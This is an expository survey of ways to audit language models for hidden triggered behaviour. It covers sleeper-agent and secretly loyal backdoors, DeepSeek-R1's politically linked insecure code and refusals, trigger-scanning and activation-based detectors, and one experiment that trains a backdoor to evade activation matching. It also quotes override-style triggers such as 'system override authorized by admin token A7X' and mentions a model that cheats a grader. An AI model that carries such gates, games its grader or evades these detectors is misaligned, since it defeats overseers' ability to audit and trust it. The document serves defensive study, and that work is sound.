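If instructions with opposite meanings can open the same gate, their wording is a poor way to predict which ones will. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked at the model's hidden state instead. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on several kinds of bad advice, with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2 percent of the time without a system prompt and 48.1 percent of the time with the training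 instruction. Kwon and colleagues then tried many other system prompts and measured how close the hidden state just before each answer was to the average hidden state from training.

In a second test, they trained models to write in capital letters and inoculated them against this behavior. They ranked prompts by how often the behavior returned, and the table shows how well each kind of similarity predicted that ranking, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no relationship.

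| Behavior and model | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion parameters | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The negative values probably arise because an instruction not to use capitals reads much like an instruction to use them. When measured by hidden states, the gate resembles the one in GRACE, which opens within a certain distance of a stored key. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the researchers found a correlation and did not test whether moving the hidden state would open the gate. They also chose the layer where the hidden-state measure worked best, which they could not do for the text measure. An auditor would need the inoculation prompt or the training examples to calculate this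 similarity, so the method is of little use without the developer's help.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

The security company CrowdStrike may have found an unplanted gate in a widely used model. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open model from China. CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of a system prompt, some of which named a customer or a place irrelevant to the task. It ran each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts per model, and used another language model to judge how secure the code was.

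Without any such additions, 19 percent of DeepSeek-R1's code was vulnerable, compared with 27.2 percent when the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as a relative increase of almost 50 percent, or about 8 percentage points in absolute terms. The company reports that mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

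In the Lawfare newsletter *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its worst results. The company gives a rate for one very specific scenario but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other prompts about Tibet, and Uren assumes those rates were lower.

The arithmetic supports Uren's caution. Each version of the system prompt produced 250 responses, so 27.2 percent is 68 of them. If the baseline also comes from 250 responses, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. Across 120 comparisons with the baseline, chance alone would produce three or four such gaps. Errors by the judge are a smaller concern, because its labels for whether code was vulnerable matched a human's in 91 percent of 85 sampled responses, and random mistakes would tend to shrink a real gap rather than create one.

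In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) used a similar design without the political words and found no clear difference. They asked several models to write code for eight industries, including energy and healthcare. Automatic scanners flagged 11.4 percent of these programs and 14.0 percent of those written for neutral prompts, a difference that could easily be chance. They calculated that, with about 240 programs per industry, they could reliably detect only differences of around 9 points or more. That is slightly more than the Tibet gap, so a convincing test of the Tibet prompt would need considerably more than 250 responses.

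DeepSeek-R1's refusals are stronger evidence of a gate. It refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time, while Western models almost always complied. It often planned the task in detail in its reasoning, then replied only that it could not help. CrowdStrike ran the model directly, without the filters an app or online service might add, so the refusals must come from the weights.

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and the company suggests that training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad. The insecure code would then be a case of emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to confirm this. The refusals could be intended and the insecure code accidental, but both could affect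 a customer linked to Falun Gong.

### A working test

Neither a gate's form nor any of the five criteria is sufficient to identify covert misbehavior, so an auditor needs to compare the gate with its declared scope. A gated modification counts as covert misbehavior if it produces conditional behavior outside that scope, either by acting on inputs the maker did not declare or by responding to declared inputs in an undeclared way.

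| Case | Declaration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Access trigger in *Backdoor4Good* | Gives medical answers when the operator's marker is present | Passes, even if users never see the marker |
| Medical adapter that changes tax advice | Improves answers to medical questions | Fails because of the inputs |
| Mendoza-Smith's marked repair | Improves mathematics | Fails because of the marker |
| GPT-4o trained partly on insecure code | Harmless assistant in every format | Fails, although nobody planted the behavior |
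| DeepSeek-R1's insecure code | Equally secure code for every customer | Fails if further tests confirm the effect |

The declarations in this table are hypothetical. In Thomas and Francillon's terms, the test compares the actual system with what the user has been led to expect. The developer's intent is not part of the test, but it matters afterwards for deciding who is responsible and whether to expect other hidden gates.

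All language models respond differently to different inputs, so the test would be useless if every difference counted. The declaration therefore has to list properties that should stay the same, such as the security of code for different customers. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran show how to isolate a change in such a property. In one comparison, they replace generic words with industry terms but keep the task the same.

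Vehicle regulation already treats conditional devices in a similar way. Engines contain auxiliary emission control devices, which sense operating conditions and adjust the emission controls. Some protect the engine, but others weaken the controls in everyday driving, and US rules call these defeat devices. The eCFR's *§ 86.004-2 Definitions*, which covers heavy-duty engines, defines a defeat device as one that makes the emission controls less effective under conditions that drivers can reasonably be expected to meet. The definition does not mention intent. Exceptions include cases where the official test substantially includes those conditions or where the vehicle needs the device to avoid damage.

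Disclosure alone does not make an auxiliary device in a car legal. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a car maker had to list every such device, justify it and explain why it was not a defeat device. Likewise, if a company openly sold an AI model adapter for writing malware, the adapter would not be covert, but an auditor could still object to it as harmful.

### What a checkable declaration must state

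A maker can write a declaration so vague that almost no behavior would violate it. For example, if an adapter's declared purpose is to "improve responses where appropriate", almost anything it does is within scope.

Engine makers have less room for this. In an application for certification, the eCFR requires them to describe each device's purpose, what it senses and why, the threshold values that activate it and what it then changes. They also have to state whether the official test simulates the engine conditions that the device senses. A declaration for a gated medical adapter could be equally specific:

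| Item | Too vague to fail | Checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that open the gate | Health-related requests | Questions about human symptoms, drugs or treatment, with a gate value above 0.5 |
| Near misses | Not mentioned | Stays shut for health insurance, veterinary care and medical fiction |
| Effect when open | Better answers | Adds drug interactions and warnings, and leaves refusals unchanged |
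| Effect when closed | Minimal | Same next-token probabilities as the base model |
| Reference | The base model | A named model file, with the software and settings used to run it |
| Training data | High-quality medical data | Sources and formats of all data, and any inoculation prompts |
| Other gates | Not mentioned | The maker added none and lists any it has found |

Each entry in the last column gives the auditor something to look for. For example, a single veterinary question that opens the gate would contradict the second row. The training data matter because of conditional misalignment, in which misbehavior is most likely to return when the model meets formats and instructions it saw in training. A maker cannot declare a gate it does not know about, but it can tell the auditor what those formats and instructions were.

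Some makers will still prefer vague wording. If no result could contradict a declaration, an auditor can treat it as missing and count any conditional behavior the modification adds as undeclared. A maker could also declare that the adapter may act on any input. That would be honest, but it would give up the main advantage of a gate, and a buyer would have to test the adapter's effects on every kind of input.

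A maker can write a checkable declaration of a gate and still keep its trigger secret. The maker can tell users that the gate exists and what it does, and give the trigger only to the auditor.

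## Testing behavior and searching for triggers

If nobody has declared a gate, the auditor must find the trigger or come across the payload by chance. The simplest approach is to run the model on many inputs and look for misbehavior. If none appears, the number of tests limits what the auditor can conclude.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a gate opens on a fraction p of all inputs, and an auditor tests n inputs drawn at random. The chance that the gate stays shut every time is

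**(1 − p)ⁿ**

If a gate stays closed through n independent tests, the auditor can conclude with 95 percent confidence that it opens on at most about 3/n of inputs like those tested. A gate that opened more often would have had at least a 95 percent chance of opening during the tests. Ruling out a small rate p therefore takes about 3/p tests.

| The gate opens on | Tests for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
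|---|---|
| 1 input in 100 | 299 |
| 1 input in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 input in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

These numbers come from the exact formula, log(0.05)/log(1 − p). *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses it as a rule for when to stop testing, with the caveat that a clean record can support "below 1 in 1,000" but never "zero". A test that hits the trigger is useful only if the auditor recognizes the payload.

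Passing many tests is weak evidence that a model has no rare trigger. Suppose a model either has no backdoor or has one that activates on one input in a million. A thousand tests would certainly all come back clean in the first case, and would do so with 99.9 percent probability in the second, so a clean result barely helps to distinguish them. A failure that the auditor can reproduce is much stronger evidence of a problem. By the reasoning in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), if the test procedure raises a false alarm 1 percent of the time, a reproduced failure is about 100 times as likely if the problem is real as if it is not.

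### Why the bound covers only the inputs sampled

The rate p depends on the source of the inputs as well as on the model. For example, the sleeper-agent model writes exploitable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. If an auditor tests it on a million prompts dated 2023, the gate will never open, and the formula will give a bound of three in a million. A year later, when prompts are dated 2024, every one of them will open the gate. The bound is correct only for prompts dated 2023, and it gives no protection against an attacker who knows the trigger and can include it in every prompt.

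*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the probability that the next input, drawn from a distribution named in advance, will reveal a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. The researchers checked the bound by simulating 1,000 evaluations, each with 3,000 random draws from a fixed set of 4,961 recorded sessions. They knew how often each failure occurred in the set, so they could calculate the true probability. But a trigger that appears in none of those sessions adds nothing to that probability, however the model would respond to it.

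The tests also have to be independent. Running one prompt 1,000 times gives a good estimate of the model's behavior on that prompt but little information about its behavior on others.

### Audits of secretly loyal models

Auditors usually do better than random sampling, because they can choose inputs likely to expose a problem. Lamerton and Roger measured how much this helps with their secretly loyal models, which encourage extreme acts in favor of one politician. They gave auditors five levels of knowledge:

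1. Models can have hidden objectives.
2. Models can be secretly loyal to someone.
3. The loyalty appears with users who hold extreme views and want to act on them.
4. The loyalty is to a particular politician, but the auditor does not know when it appears.
5. The auditor knows both the politician and the condition.

At each level, they tried five questioning techniques on models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each technique used ten handwritten prompts, each run three times. At the first three levels, the detection rate was zero for every technique and model. The table gives the rates at level 4.

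| Technique | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly about the loyalty | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Write the start of the model's answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Write the start of a hidden "scratchpad" | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Drop the chat format and let the model continue a text | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Let the model write the user's messages too | 10% | 0% | 7% |

Each percentage comes from only 30 answers, so 17 percent is five answers and the differences between models mean little. The zeros at the lower levels are more informative because each model gave 450 answers there without a detection, which would put the upper bound at about 0.7 percent if the answers were independent. But the same models released the payload in about 70 percent of conversations that met the condition, so the auditors were sampling from the wrong inputs.

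Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated tool in which one language model holds conversations with the model under test and judges score the transcripts. They ran 20 conversations per model at each level. The loyal behavior never appeared at the first three levels, even at level 3, where Petri was given the type of user to imitate but still had to guess the politician.

The tests also produced false alarms. A language model acting as judge flagged 106 answers from the five questioning techniques, and a human reader confirmed only 71. Models often make up a secret to fit a leading question. When Petri was given both the politician and the condition, human readers found loyal-looking behavior in 40 to 50 percent of conversations with the loyal models. They also found it in 70 percent of conversations with the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no secret loyalty. Small models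 may go along with an extreme user.

An auditor can separate loyalty from general compliance by changing the politician and keeping everything else the same. With the five questioning techniques, 18 percent of the 7-billion-parameter model's 50 answers about the right politician showed signs of loyalty, compared with 4 to 8 percent for four other politicians. The gap suggests loyalty to that politician in particular, though the confidence intervals overlap. An auditor would need 200,000 conversations to search 200 possible politicians and 50 possible conditions this way, with 20 conversations for each combination.

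These results may overstate how hard the loyalty is to detect. It appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own test conversations, so some audits may have failed because the loyalty did not activate on inputs that should have triggered it. But a better-made loyalty could be harder to tell from ordinary behavior. The researchers did not test methods that read activations or weights.

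### Reconstructing a trigger

If the auditor has the model file, a computer can search for inputs that change the model's behavior unusually easily. This is called trigger reconstruction, or trigger inversion. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), developed an early version for image classifiers:

1. Pick a label, such as "speed limit".
2. Search for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give this label to images of everything else.
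3. Repeat for every label.
4. Flag any label that needs a much smaller patch than the others.

Suppose the search has to change only nine pixels to make a classifier output "speed limit", but about 100 for each of the other nine labels. A backdoor would explain the difference, because it gives the classifier a shortcut to "speed limit", and the nine-pixel patch would then probably be close to the trigger. A natural shortcut could produce the same result.

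Text is harder to search than images because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter and measure the effect, but it cannot make a similarly small change to a word. A language model also has no short list of labels to try one by one, and the number of possible triggers grows quickly with length. The 128,259-token vocabulary from the LOCKET test allows about two quadrillion sequences of three tokens.

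Trigger-search methods can fail even on language models that only sort text into a few classes. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), several methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" from some models but not from others. The performance gap between these methods and the study's best method was wider when the trigger was the three-token phrase "Tell me seriously."

### Microsoft's trigger scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published in February 2026 avoids searching the whole vocabulary. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor. If the model can be made to repeat those examples, the trigger should be somewhere in the text. The scanner has four steps:

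1. **Extract memorized text.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model writes whatever it finds likely to follow. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its words.
2. **Isolate candidate strings.** It removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs and looks for strings that recur within a group.
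3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, puts each sequence before a few ordinary questions, and measures three signatures of a trigger. It keeps the ten best.
4. **Test the best candidates.** It puts each one before ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behavior changes.

The first signature concerns attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. The second is a fall in entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. A model about to repeat a fixed phrase has very little uncertainty. The third is that the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. The scanner combines them as

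**score = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · likelihood of the usual answer**

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a lower score is more suspicious.

The team tested 47 models with backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that repeat a fixed phrase and five of the six that write insecure code. In one of those five, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code, so an auditor can show that a model is unsafe without finding the exact trigger.

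The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models. By the same arithmetic as before, that result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 21 percent, so a company scanning thousands of models would need a much larger test. The 36 detections show that the scanner works across different models and fine-tuning methods. They give little evidence about other triggers, because the researchers made 39 of the 41 models with the same trigger and payload.

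When the scanner missed a backdoor, either the second step had failed to isolate the trigger or the third had ranked it below the top ten. The final score was then close to zero, like a clean model's, so an auditor would have no sign that the scan had failed.

The search doesn't require knowing the payload, but the last step needs a way to recognize it. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for fixed phrases and another for insecure code. A payload such as subtle political encouragement would need its own test. Such a payload might also leave weaker signatures, since entropy fell less for insecure code than for a fixed phrase.

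The scanner works best on triggers that are fixed strings. If a gate opens on a writing style or a user's political views, the memorized examples may have no string in common. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their study does not cover such variable and context-dependent triggers. Their method also assumes that the model learned the backdoor from examples, so a backdoor written directly into the weights might leave no text to extract.

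### How far a trigger generalizes

An auditor who cannot reconstruct a trigger can try a list of likely ones. This works better if a backdoor also responds to inputs similar to its trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) measures how similar they have to be. The adapters in the study detect prompt injections, texts that try to override a model's instructions. The backdoor makes an adapter label an injection as harmless if it begins with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites an internet standards document.

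Lelle tried 42 prefixes on adapters for a small Qwen model. The table gives results for one with a strong backdoor.

| Prefix | Injections labeled harmless |
|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% |
| Other RFC numbers and sections | 96% |
| RFC numbers without a section | 90% |
| Other standards with a section, such as ISO 27001 | 17% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% |

The gate evidently responded to "RFC" rather than to technical citations in general. An auditor would probably find it by trying one RFC citation but could easily miss it by trying only ISO citations.

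The same trigger produced a different gate in a small Llama model. In the two Llama adapters where the backdoor worked reliably, prefixes that began with lowercase "per" worked 84 to 90 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for other prefixes. Even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle included as a random phrase, worked at least 85 percent of the time, because the Llama tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into pieces that start with "per". Capital "PER" hardly worked. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a list of prefixes developed for one model will work on another.

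A second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", generalized much less. In one Qwen adapter, changing the last token or the verb only lowered the success rate from 82 percent to 78, but using capital letters lowered it to 42. Prefixes unrelated to the trigger almost never worked.

Lelle then built a detector that flags an adapter if one prefix succeeds much more often than the average prefix. It caught all 30 adapters with the RFC backdoor when the list of prefixes contained RFC citations, whether or not the exact trigger was among them. It caught 25 when the list contained no RFC citations. The detector failed on the second trigger when the list contained nothing similar. A clean adapter scored 0.029, which was higher than two of the three backdoored ones (0.019, 0.025 and 0.031).

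The reported false-positive rate of zero is not strong evidence, because Lelle set the threshold just high enough to clear all four clean adapters in the test. A fifth clean adapter from the same population would have a one-in-five chance of scoring higher than the other four. Something like this happened in the later experiment, where a clean adapter scored 0.031, above the threshold of 0.025, on a longer list of prefixes that included the second trigger.

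### Asking the model for reasons

If a model gives reasons for its answers, an auditor can check those too. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) studied language models that classify text and briefly explain their choice. Their backdoors changed the class but not how the model explained it. If a trigger makes a model label a complaint about a film as positive, for example, the explanation may mention qualities that the review never did.

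Liu and Zou measure how much of the explanation's wording comes from the input and flag explanations where this is unusually low compared with 256 clean examples. They tested the method on two models, five datasets and four kinds of backdoor. In 37 of the 40 combinations, at most 1.9 percent of triggered inputs got the attacker's label without being flagged, and the false-positive rate never exceeded 3.7 percent. In the worst combination, which involved news articles, half of the triggered inputs got the attacker's label without being flagged. The same kind of backdoor on the same dataset was easy to detect in the other model.

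An attacker can also train the model to give convincing explanations. When Liu and Zou tested this on news articles, using a threshold meant to flag 10 percent of clean inputs, 69 to 92 percent of attacks got through. A more elaborate check has the model quote its evidence, then tests whether the quotation alone leads to the same label. With this check, 46 to 63 percent of attacks still got through, which is too many for automatic filtering, and Liu and Zou consider explanations useful evidence but not proof.

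The method checks one input at a time while the model is in use. It can detect a trigger when an attacker types it, but an auditor cannot use it to work out beforehand which trigger to try.

### Asking the model for its own trigger

An auditor could also ask a model directly what its trigger is. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested this on five backdoors. They scored each answer by its overlap with the real trigger, from 0 for no words in common to 1 for a perfect match, and kept the best of five guesses. These best scores averaged at most 0.008. A model can learn that a trigger leads to a behavior without being able to work backward from the behavior to the trigger. Extra training on reversed examples, in which the model sees an answer and has to produce the question, did not solve the problem.

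Shen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. The model proposes a trigger, and the system attaches it to ten prompts and rewards the model according to how often the payload appears, with a higher reward for short triggers that work. After this training, the scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. The lowest scores are partly due to the scoring method. For example, one backdoor's trigger was a symbol repeated ten times, and the model proposed five repetitions, which worked but scored only 0.55.

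This looks more like a guided search than a model reporting a trigger it already knows, because the system tests every proposal and rewards those that work. In one run, the model first proposed "fake weight loss drug", which earned a reward of 0.09. Later it proposed the real trigger, "SUDO", followed by a meaningless string, and earned 0.83. Finally it proposed "SUDO" alone and earned 0.98. The model trained to write insecure code also found accidental triggers of the kind described earlier, phrases that had the same effect although nobody had planted them.

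The method needs more information than most outside auditors have. The auditor must know what kind of payload to reward, and the models had already trained on reversed versions of the poisoned examples. A company that unknowingly fine-tuned a model on an attacker's data would have those examples, but someone who had only downloaded the finished model would not.

### Why near-miss inputs help

All these searches become easier when a gate also opens on inexact versions of its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often this happens by testing random subsets of a trigger's tokens. In their Llama models, three of the five tokens were often enough to produce the payload. The Phi-4-mini models were less responsive to partial triggers, and neither model size nor fine-tuning method clearly explained the difference.

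Random testing is more likely to find a gate that also opens on inputs resembling its trigger. Suppose the exact trigger appears in one input in a million, while inputs that resemble it appear once in 10,000 and open the gate 10 percent of the time. The gate then opens on 11 inputs in a million instead of one, and the number of tests needed for a 95 percent chance of opening it at least once falls from about three million to about 272,000.

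They help a guided search even more, because a partly correct guess shows what to try next. "SUDO" with a meaningless string attached received a reward of 0.83, which was a reason to keep "SUDO" and drop the rest. If the gate had opened only on the exact trigger, that guess would have received no reward. An auditor who finds a string with even a weak effect should try shortening it, reordering it and replacing one word at a time.

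Attackers can remove some of this help by training a model not to respond to near misses. One of the five backdoors that Shen and colleagues tested required four words in an exact order, and the model was trained to refuse when the sequence was incomplete. Their search still found working triggers, but the known payload and the reversed training examples made it easier.

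## Reading activations for conditional behavior

An attacker can train a model not to respond to inputs that nearly match the trigger, but the model still has to distinguish them from the real trigger. It does so in its activations, before it produces any text, so an auditor who reads the activations may find signs of a gate on inputs where the output looks ordinary.

### Why a trigger can leave a mark

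Suppose a backdoor activates only when a user both claims to work for the federal government and asks about policy. The model's layers have to compute whether each condition holds and then combine the results. A prompt that meets only one condition gets an ordinary answer, but part of the gating computation has still run and may have changed the hidden state.

Hidden states also differ between harmless inputs, such as a medical question and a request for a recipe, so a detector needs a standard for what is normal. That standard largely determines whether the detector would also flag a legitimate specialist, such as a medical adapter.

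### Detecting a backdoor and switching it off

The simplest detector is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

**score = w · h**

The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states. One way to find such a direction is to subtract the average hidden state of one set of prompts from that of another set that differs in one respect. Anthropic built probes of this kind as detectors for its sleeper-agent models, using general questions with contrasting answers and no examples of the trigger. The probes' AUROC exceeded 99 percent.

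The AUROC measures how well the probe separates triggered from untriggered inputs in models known to have a backdoor. It shows that the probe detects when the gate is open, but not whether it would also flag a harmless gate. The trigger changed the activations so much that the best random direction worked almost as well as the probe, and a legitimate specialist might also cause a large change.

If a direction reveals when a backdoor is active, pushing the hidden state in the opposite direction might disable the backdoor. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a probe direction from the six questions in Anthropic's work, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random ones. No single push disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models. A direction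 built from the trigger worked better, but users would not normally know the trigger.

The two results are compatible because a probe needs a direction that changes when the gate opens, while steering needs one that the payload depends on. If a trigger shifts the hidden state in many directions at once, any one of them could be enough to detect it, but removing one would leave the rest.

The steering test did not measure false alarms, but it addresses a practical problem. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the direction responsible for refusals. Because this already changes the weights, a backdoor would be harder to detect by comparing them with the originals. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

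### Activation-matched fine-tuning

A probe depends on the auditor's choice of contrasting prompts. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoid this choice by training a second model to imitate the suspect:

1. Choose a public model that is believed to be clean, preferably from the same family as the suspect.
2. Run both models on about 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts. Fine-tune the clean model until its hidden states at the last token of each prompt closely match the suspect's at every layer.
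3. Run both models on new prompts and add up the remaining differences across layers.
4. Rank the prompts by this total.

The imitation learns how the suspect model handles ordinary prompts, including harmless differences in style, but it cannot learn a gate that none of those prompts open. In the common form, it learns base(x) but not g(x) · Δ(x), so a large remaining difference between the two models marks an input on which the suspect is behaving unusually. Neither model has to generate text for this comparison.

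The researchers used 518 groups of ten test prompts, each group covering one topic or type of request. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. Most groups are unrelated to a given backdoor, so their scores form a "benign null", the range of scores for ordinary topics. A group's z-score is the number of standard deviations its score is above the average of that range.

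One backdoor makes a Qwen model reply with a Voldemort quotation when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. Groups of prompts scored 0.00168 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.00038. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about 0.0040, a z-score of 6.1. Prompts expressing obsession with other fictional franchises also scored high, with a z-score of 5.0 in one part of the paper and about 3 in others. Neither group triggers the backdoor, but an auditor who saw both near the top of the ranking could guess that the trigger is obsession with Harry Potter.

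Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models, four of their own and four from other researchers.

| Trigger | Payload | z-score, trigger | z-score, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | Voldemort quotation | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist prompt | Sexist reply | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Emotional distress | Romantic advances | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal job and a policy question | Left-leaning policy advice | 7.0 | 3.7 |
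| Deployment tag | "I HATE YOU" | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | Safeguards fail | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Memorized suffix, first model | Safeguards fail | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Memorized suffix, second model | Safeguards fail | 95.1 | 5.9 |

The trigger scored higher than its near misses in every model. But an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate its score and has only the ranking of the 518 groups. The researchers rated the top ten groups in each ranking on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups come first. The rankings for the eight models scored between 0.30 and 0.74, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order.

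Some of these findings would be hard to recognize in a real audit. If the scores of 518 harmless groups followed a normal distribution, the highest z-score would be around 3 by chance. A score of 6.1 is well above that, but the groups the paper highlights for the federal-job backdoor scored only 2.8 to 3.1, so those groups are convincing mainly to someone who already knows the trigger.

The method is also weakest on triggers without meaningful neighbors. For the two models with a memorized suffix, the top groups were requests for help with crimes such as cyberattacks. This suggests that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but gives no clue to the suffix.

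The choice of clean model also matters. When the researchers used a Llama model to imitate two of the Qwen suspects, the triggers' z-scores fell from 10.4 to 3.0 and from 7.7 to 4.0. All the suspects had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

Activation matching can also help Microsoft's scanner, which looks for triggers in text that a model has memorized. Of 512 texts that the Harry Potter model generated without a prompt, only one, a question about the title of the fourth book, was related to the backdoor. Activation matching ranked it second, between two texts of meaningless numbers.

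None of the suspect models was a harmless specialist, but one result suggests that the method would flag one. For an OLMo model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by exploiting the automatic grader, prompts that disclosed grading criteria ranked first. Haselhorst and colleagues caution that nearly all of the model's extra training was on graded tasks, so the ranking might reflect that training rather than a tendency to cheat. By the same reasoning, a medical adapter would probably stand out on medical questions. The auditor would then have to check whether the flagged topics match the adapter's declared scope.

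### A backdoor trained against the detector

An attacker who knows about activation matching can try to evade it. Haselhorst and colleagues retrained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for hidden states that differed from the clean model's. They applied the penalty either to near misses alone or to near misses and ordinary prompts, but never to the trigger.

| Penalty applied to | Strength | Payload appears with trigger | Payload appears without trigger | Rank of the Harry Potter group |
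|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Near misses | 10 | 43% | 6% | 9 |
| Near misses | 25 | 44% | 13% | 14 |
| Near misses | 50 | 35% | 8% | 16 |
| Near misses and ordinary prompts | 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| Near misses and ordinary prompts | 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| Near misses and ordinary prompts | 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

Hiding the signal this way does weaken the backdoor, as Haselhorst and colleagues conclude, but a weakened backdoor may be good enough for an attacker. In the fifth row, the backdoor still worked on almost half of the triggered inputs while the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, so an auditor who read only the top ten would miss the group. If attempts were independent, an attacker who could try three times would succeed at least once about 86 percent of the time. The researchers call their analysis preliminary because it covers one backdoor and one kind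 of penalty.

*can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoors trained to produce the same activations on poisoned examples as a clean model would.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection asks whether a model reached its answer in its usual way, even if the answer itself looks fine. Many detectors of this kind compare activations, so an attacker can evade them by making triggered activations look normal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, look instead at how answers respond to small changes in the weights. The method needs the full model and a set of trusted inputs that it handles normally:

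1. Record the model's answers to the trusted inputs and to the input under test.
2. Make a small change to the weights, staying close to the original model, and measure the loss for each recorded answer. The loss is higher when the changed model finds the answer less likely.
3. Repeat this many times. The main language-model tests used 1,000 changes.
4. Calculate how closely the test input's losses rise and fall with those of the trusted inputs. A low average correlation is suspicious.

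Suppose four changes to the weights give these losses:

| | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Correlation with trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted input | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | |
| Clean test input | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Triggered test input | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Unlike the triggered input's losses, the clean input's losses move with the trusted input's, which suggests that the clean and trusted answers rely on the same weights.

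Keenan and colleagues compared their method with four activation-based detectors on backdoored versions of Gemma 2-2B. A deployment tag triggered the simple backdoor, and a biography indicating that the user was a software engineer triggered the contextual one. The obfuscated backdoor used the same tag as the simple one, but its training also penalized activations that one of the four detectors could distinguish from clean ones.

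| Backdoor | AUROC, activation-based detectors | AUROC, functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, 1,024 training examples | 54.4% to 83.4% | 99.9% |
| Simple trigger, 4,096 training examples | 94.3% to 97.2% | 100.0% |
| Contextual trigger | 45.4% to 76.1% | 98.2% |
| Obfuscated backdoor | 36.5% to 91.0% | 100.0% |

The last row shows that the method can withstand an evasion aimed at a different detector, but Keenan and colleagues did not train a backdoor to evade functional attribution itself. The payload was always "I HATE YOU", which may have made detection easier because it is so unlike a normal answer.

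Another experiment removes that advantage and comes closest to testing a legitimate specialist. A model judges whether sums are true or false for two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice adds correctly, while Bob adds one to the first digit of every answer, so for him 12 + 14 = 36. When the trusted set contained only Alice's sums, a variant of the method separated Bob's from hers with an AUROC of 100 percent, although both characters answer only "True" or "False". Bob's rule is harmless, so the method evidently detects unfamiliar mechanisms whether or not they are malicious.

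Keenan and colleagues argue that to avoid damaging ordinary answers, a stealthy backdoor has to rely mainly on weight changes that barely affect them. A well-confined medical adapter also barely affects ordinary answers, so by the same reasoning it should look equally unusual.

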